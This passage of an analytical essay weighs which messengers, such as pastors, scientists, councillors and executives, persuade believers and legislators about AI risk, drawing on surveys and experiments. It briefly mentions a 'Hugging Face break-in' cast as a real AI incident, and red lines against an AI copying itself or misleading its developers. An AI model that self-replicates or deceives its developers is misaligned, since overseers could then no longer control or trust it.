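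However, the argument depends on how AI affects work. At the National Conservatism Conference, Miller told Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, that the industry explicitly wants "mass unemployment". A mother can't do her job from home if it disappears. Miller and Boyle can both claim to defend the family, and a conservative Christian has to decide which of their predictions is more likely.

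Newsbeast reports that Thiel identifies people who want to regulate or slow technology with the Antichrist, the great enemy of Christ in the last days. He has argued in interviews and lectures that fear of catastrophe could drive people to accept a tyrannical world government. A Christian who accepts this would expect the Antichrist to give a frightening warning and then call for an international treaty, so stronger evidence of danger might make her more suspicious of the speaker. A better argument or a pastor's introduction would not easily remove that suspicion.

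Thiel's own Christian listeners may not count him as an insider, though. The Western Journal columnist quotes him as saying that death is "a terrible, terrible thing" and that he prefers to fight it. The columnist also calls death an enemy, but believes that Christ's resurrection has already answered it, and so sees Thiel's investments in longer life as part of the problem.

Lacey wants Black churches to learn AI tools and sit "at the tables where the builders of these tools make decisions". His case for AI has nothing to do with the last days. He also cites OpenAI's report on faith with approval and says that a report on faith and AI featured him. A parishioner who learns this may wonder whether the industry recruited him.

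Newsbeast says the billionaires' strategy seems to be working, since surveys show conservative voters becoming less suspicious of AI. Trump's support for the industry could easily explain the same trend.

### What surveys of believers show

Barna, a research firm that studies religion, surveyed just over 1,500 American adults in November 2025 and 442 senior Protestant pastors that December. Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026) reports the percentage of each group concerned about how AI interprets Scripture.

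| Group | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Protestant pastors | 94% |
| Practising Christians | 83% |
| Non-practising Christians | 77% |
| All US adults | 74% |

Concern rises with religious commitment, but practising and non-practising Christians differ by only six points. If the survey included 400 practising and 600 non-practising Christians, that gap would have a margin of error of about five points. The two groups were also equally likely (26%) to trust AI to decide which interpretation is best. The question was about Scripture, so people who care more about Scripture would naturally be more concerned. The answers are weak evidence of how any of these groups would react to a warning about loss of control.

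Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals* describes a broader survey of 1,039 evangelicals. About seven in ten said AI made them concerned about the future, and about as many called it dangerous. But the survey included only evangelicals, so it can't show whether they worry more than other Americans. Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (2026) reports a Lifeway survey of Protestant churchgoers in which 28% disagreed that they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11% weren't sure. That leaves about 61% who were concerned, again about the church and not about human survival.

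Even a strong link between faith and fear of AI would not show that clergy persuade anyone. Churchgoers differ from other people in age and politics, which could affect their views of AI regardless of what clergy say. Congregants can also influence clergy. Hutchinson wrote his sermon because his congregants kept asking him about AI.

If most of a congregation is already worried, a pastor may be more useful for organising people than for persuading them. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Higgins that churches are good at giving people "a vehicle for advocating" for their idea of the common good. A pastor who got 40 worried people to meet their representative would have achieved something, though opinion surveys would not detect it.

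No experiment appears to have randomly assigned churchgoers to hear an AI warning from either clergy or someone else. The closest is the vaccination study in which Collins, who is a scientist and not a member of the clergy, mentioned his faith. Researchers could run such an experiment and also test vouching by having some churches hear a warning from their pastor, others from a visiting ML researcher, and the rest from the same researcher after the pastor introduces him.

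Because everyone in a church hears the same sermon, the researchers would have to randomise whole churches, whose members tend to think alike. Suppose they questioned 50 people in each of 40 churches, and 5% of the variation in opinion lay between churches. The 2,000 answers would be about as informative as answers from 580 unrelated people. Questioning 20 people in each of 100 churches would raise that to about 1,030, so the researchers should spend their money on recruiting more pastors.

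## Which messengers policymakers treat as their own

A pastor who brings 40 worried parishioners to meet their congressman has to think about the congressman's loyalties as well as theirs. Ted Lieu, for example, is a Democrat who represents part of coastal Los Angeles and one of his party's leaders in the House. He is also a lawyer, an Air Force veteran and one of the few members of Congress with a degree in computer science. An ML researcher could appeal to their shared knowledge of computing, and a retired general to their shared military service. The parishioners could remind him that they vote in his district.

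The parishioners only have to decide what they think, but Lieu also has to explain his vote to his constituents and colleagues. A messenger he sees as an outsider may therefore still help him if his voters see that person as one of theirs. He might also privately respect a researcher he would never quote in his district.

### Party, district and institution

Party and district both affect what state legislators talk about. *Bottom up top down determinants of issue attention in state politics* uses more than 122 million tweets, sent by state and national actors in 2018 and 2021, to study which groups took up an issue first and which followed. State legislators consistently responded to debates in Congress and to the public in their own states. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of the same study, adds that politically engaged partisans in the state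 had a stronger influence. A local party activist might therefore be a better messenger than a typical constituent. But tweets show what legislators talk about, which may differ from how they vote.

A local appeal can also work for only one party. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed legislators about harmful childhood experiences. Some emails included data on what these experiences cost public services in the legislator's own state. This data made Democrats more likely to open the emails, but not Republicans. Democrats may have been more interested in the subject, so this doesn't show that Republicans care less about their states.

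Legislators also see themselves as members of an institution. Before the 2026 midterms, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, gave senators a classified briefing without the legally required update on defence strategy. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing on US defense* quotes complaints from Democrats and Republicans. "They owe us a report," said Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, and by "us" he meant the Senate, not his party. Party still mattered to some of his colleagues, though. Jim Banks, another Republican, said Colby had answered all his questions.

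An official who warns about AI could appeal to the same institutional pride by saying that companies are keeping Congress in the dark. This would be partly true. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over regulation. The restriction comes from within Congress, not from the companies, but it leaves senators less able to test what anyone tells them about those tools, and so more dependent on the messenger.

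### Hearings and closed doors

In a congressional hearing, Republicans and Democrats sit on opposite sides, take turns asking questions, and usually invite their own witnesses. Almost every visible difference in the room follows party lines, which gives party what Oakes called comparative fit. If the Democrats invite an ML researcher, some Republicans will think of her as the Democrats' witness before she speaks. Cameras also remind legislators that voters, donors and party leaders may watch a clip later.

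A private meeting has no seating plan or cameras, and other audiences cannot overhear it. A legislator can then ask questions as a parent, as a former prosecutor or naval officer, or as a member of the committee that will have to write the bill.

But legislators remain aware of their party in private meetings. They know who arranged the meeting and who else agreed to come, and they can expect colleagues to ask about it afterwards. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned legislators to hear the same AI warning in public or in private, so the predicted difference between the two settings rests on Turner's theory and on reports from people who brief politicians.

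### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran the largest experiment on how American legislators respond to information about AI. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether an email told a story, offered expert information or only described the think tank, and whether it emphasised technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. They then measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link to a fact sheet or story, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy.

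Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with emails that only described the organisation. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the basic email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party.

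Schiff and Schiff (2024) gave examples of the stories in a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. One was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than those that meet for only a month or so a year. Legislators in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI were also more likely to respond.

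All the emails came through one non-partisan think tank, so the experiment can't show whether legislators would have paid more attention to a veteran, a constituent or an ML researcher. It does show that an organisation few of them belonged to could get their attention with either facts or a story. But a click takes very little effort, and an aide may have made it.

Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports five trials on drug policy that bear more directly on whether it matters who is speaking. Legislators' offices clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience with substance use, or why they had decided to study it, than when the email had no story. In later trials, stories about somebody else didn't help and sometimes reduced engagement.

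This seems to conflict with the success of the Williams story, which the think tank told about someone else. The comparison groups may explain why. Schiff and Schiff compared stories with emails that said little about AI, while the Penn State team compared them with emails that already contained the information. A second-hand story may help when an email would otherwise say little, but add nothing to a good fact sheet. For AI warnings, this is a reason to let Coxon tell legislators why he resigned instead of having a campaigner do it for him.

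### A scientist or a fellow councillor

In an experiment reported in *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) helped an Oxford University programme invite local politicians in six countries to a webinar on cutting emissions in April 2021. In most countries, half the invitations came from a climate scientist and half from a "fellow local representative", a British councillor. The researchers expected politicians to respond better to another politician. The team sent 21,932 emails and analysed the 5,298 that recipients opened.

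The table compares the scientist's invitation with the councillor's. The 95% confidence intervals come from a rough calculation based on the published results.

| Response | Five European countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked at least one link (percentage points) | +2.3 (0.2 to 4.4) | -4.2 (-10.1 to 1.7) |
| Number of links clicked | +0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | -0.05 (-0.27 to 0.17) |

European officials preferred the scientist, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. The abstract says that American officials "responded negatively" to scientists, but the American result is too imprecise to support that. It is compatible with anything from a fairly large preference for the councillor to a small preference for the scientist. The difference between European and American officials is only just larger than chance would easily produce.

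The European result counts against choosing messengers for holding the same office as the audience, but the two senders also differed in status. The scientist was a professor who had co-written a major report for the UN's climate panel, and the councillor came from a midsize city. A more prominent politician might have done better. One of the links also led to the sender's own website, so some of the extra clicks may have come from people curious about the professor.

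Nineteen days after the invitation, the researchers sent everyone the same email asking their local government to join a campaign for net-zero emissions. Whether the invitation had come from the scientist or the councillor made no detectable difference to how many officials clicked the link to join, even in Europe, where the preferred messenger had drawn more attention at first.

### Before the parties took sides

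Legislators who hear a warning about immigration usually know which party the speaker's argument belongs to. For several years they lacked such cues on AI, because neither party owned the issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, examines state lawmaking between 2019 and 2022, when AI had no committee system or lobby of its own and legislators could treat it as a matter of privacy, policing, employment or insurance.

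The researchers identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how people define the problem, which policy they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area they attach it to. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that assesses whether defendants should stay in jail before trial met resistance when its supporters talked about racial bias. They began to emphasize transparency instead and removed a requirement to show that the software was unbiased. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

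One of the bill's most influential supporters, Jeff Clayton, ran a trade group for companies that insure bail. The software threatened their business because defendants released without bail don't need to pay them. Despite this obvious financial motive, Clayton helped draft the bill and supported its Republican sponsor. Republican legislators may therefore listen more to an industry that expects to lose from AI than to an independent critic.

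Academics may help keep an issue from becoming partisan, although the evidence is thin. In 2021, ten insurance associations and twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups took opposite sides on a Colorado bill on AI in insurance. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes. But the second bill mainly concerned police and schools, and the companies that opposed it were poorly organised. Either of these differences, rather than the academics' support, could explain the extra Republican votes.

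The researchers also asked 129 state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. They ranked academics slightly lower than Democrats did on AI in general, but both parties on average ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competition. Academics may therefore do better with Republicans when they stick to a specific question than when they discuss AI policy as a whole. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

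By 2023, local officials of both parties had become more willing to regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. If each survey included 200 Republicans, the margin of error on their change would be about 9 points, and a 25-point rise would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

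OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. But Hinton also left Google and began warning about AI in public around the time of the second survey, so the officials had encountered both a new technology and a new messenger. Hatz and colleagues asked officials about their beliefs but didn't ask who had influenced them. About half of the officials (52%) said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that many would have welcomed advice.

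These figures date from before the officials' parties had taken clear positions. Since then, public statements by Trump and Vance have given Republican officials party cues, though not entirely consistent ones. *How New Issues Become Polarized* also notes that lobbying has become more coordinated and that legislators who agreed on mild measures, such as notifying job applicants, have begun to disagree about stronger ones. A messenger who could once present AI as a new problem now has to deal with what the parties have already said about it.

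### Hinton at the Capitol

On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at the Capitol. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had invited all his colleagues in a letter that mentioned Coxon's post and called for "SERIOUS discussions". The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra. ML researchers tended not to like Cotra's essays on AI risk in 2022. By the time of the briefing, she had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so she could tell senators about a real incident as well as the risks she feared.

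Hinton was about as expert and independent a messenger as the organisers could have found. He thought Congress had perhaps a year left to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act Before AI Becomes* (2026). He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl" and told reporters that AI was now designing better AI. Senators without access to the most advanced tools would have found that last claim particularly hard to check.

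Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attended Bernie Sanders's briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The briefing was open to both parties, but Sanders is on the left of American politics and has proposed a law to pause AI development. Republicans may have judged the event by its host before they considered its speakers. They may also have been busy, or have thought they already knew what Hinton would say.

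A campaigner could find out whether the sender matters by sending half the Republican senators an invitation from Sanders and the other half one from a Republican, but the Senate is too small for a good test. Republicans held 53 seats, so if one of 26 senators accepted Sanders's invitation, at least eight of the other 27 would have to accept the Republican's for the difference to be statistically significant. State legislatures, with more than 7,000 members in total, would allow a much better test.

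Democrats who spoke after the briefing were alarmed. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* quotes Lieu as saying that a crazy science-fiction scenario had really happened, and that humans should control AI, not the other way round. Sanders described a growing sense of urgency in Congress. These comments don't show that the briefing changed their minds, because both men were worried before they heard Hinton. Sanders's letter had warned of "extraordinary dangers", and Lieu had written in the New York Times in January 2023 that unregulated AI freaked him out.

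The briefing produced no sworn testimony or transcript. This may have encouraged frank questions, but voters can't see what senators heard or hold them to anything they said. The House left for its election recess around the same time, and NDTV Profit described AI regulation in the Senate as stalled. Thune was working with Democrats on an AI bill that month. The briefing may have contributed to that, but he could easily have been responding to Coxon, the break-in or his own voters.

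### The Security Council and the British Parliament

A week later, on 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they told the council AI could be a risk to everyone. They run rival companies, so their agreement may have impressed people who would have dismissed a warning from only one of them. But the diplomats represented their countries. To a Chinese or Russian delegate, both men were heads of American companies, and a call to slow down could sound like a way to protect America's lead. The American delegation served a president who had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

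The two men had access to one of the most powerful bodies in the world, but most of the people they spoke to couldn't decide their countries' policies. An ambassador votes on instructions from her government, so even if Amodei convinced her, she would have to convince officials at home who hadn't been in the room. The council can adopt a binding resolution only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members, who include the United States and China, vetoes it.

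ControlAI took a slower approach in Britain. It met parliamentarians from different parties individually or in small groups, so they didn't have to attend an event that a political opponent had organised. It also asked them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and said that more than 100 had done so by December 2025.

This is better evidence of influence than comments made after a briefing, because the supporters put their names to a policy. But the Westminster Parliament has around 1,400 members, and the supporters would make up only about 7% of it even if they all sat there. ControlAI also can't show how many supporters would have agreed without a meeting, since people who already worried about AI were probably more willing to meet its staff. It could have learned more by choosing at random which members to contact first, then comparing their public support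 with that of members not yet contacted.

Signing a statement also carries fairly little risk for a British politician. A backbencher can support regulation knowing that the government controls most of Parliament's time and that a bill to regulate AI may never come to a vote. If it does, his party may tell him how to vote, and his party identity could then matter much more than it did when he met ControlAI.

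### Scientists from rival countries

Scientists may get a hearing in a rival country more easily than chief executives, because they can address some of its people as colleagues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety depend on this. The meetings began near Oxford in October 2023 and have since brought Chinese and Western researchers together in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Hinton, Stuart Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

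Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on several "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Two were that a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that it should not mislead its developers about whether it could cross the other lines. The scientists agreed while their governments were competing over AI, which suggests that a shared profession can matter more than nationality, at least among people who chose to attend. The organisers presumably invited researchers who already took the danger seriously, so the agreement doesn't show that anyone persuaded anyone else.

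Turner's theory would predict both this agreement and trouble once the scientists go home. Yao and Russell have a great deal in common when they compare themselves with politicians or company executives, but they are on opposite sides when an American senator compares the United States with China. The scientists therefore can't rely on their shared profession to persuade governments. Each has to take the warning to officials in his own country, where his nationality may make him an insider.

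Yao is well placed to do this in China. He taught at leading American universities before moving to Tsinghua in 2004, so he knows both scientific communities. In June 2024, President Xi Jinping wrote him a letter praising his work since his return. The letter shows that Yao has standing with the Chinese leadership, but it was mainly about teaching and research, so it isn't evidence that Xi accepted his views on AI safety.

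The best-known Western participants have a weaker claim to be insiders in Washington. Hinton was born in Britain and lives in Canada, Bengio is Canadian, and Russell was born in Britain, though he has worked in California for decades. An American politician who wants to dismiss them can describe them as foreigners who have been meeting Chinese scientists.

The climate experiment gives some reason to think that a messenger's nationality matters less to politicians than one might expect. In Germany, Pereira and colleagues sent some invitations from a German local politician instead of the British councillor, which made almost no difference to how many officials clicked. An earlier study they cite also found no national bias in how politicians look for information. But Germany and Britain are allies, and an American senator who cites a Chinese scientist on national security takes a much bigger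 political risk than a German mayor who attends a British webinar.

A Chinese scientist may still be useful to that senator without becoming one of "us". Some conservative men in the Engagious dial tests raised a common argument against slowing down, that China would race ahead. If Yao says he fears losing control of AI, he gives the senator something an American couldn't, a reason to think that some influential people in China want limits too. The senator would still have to ask whether Yao speaks for the Chinese government, which a shared profession doesn't show.
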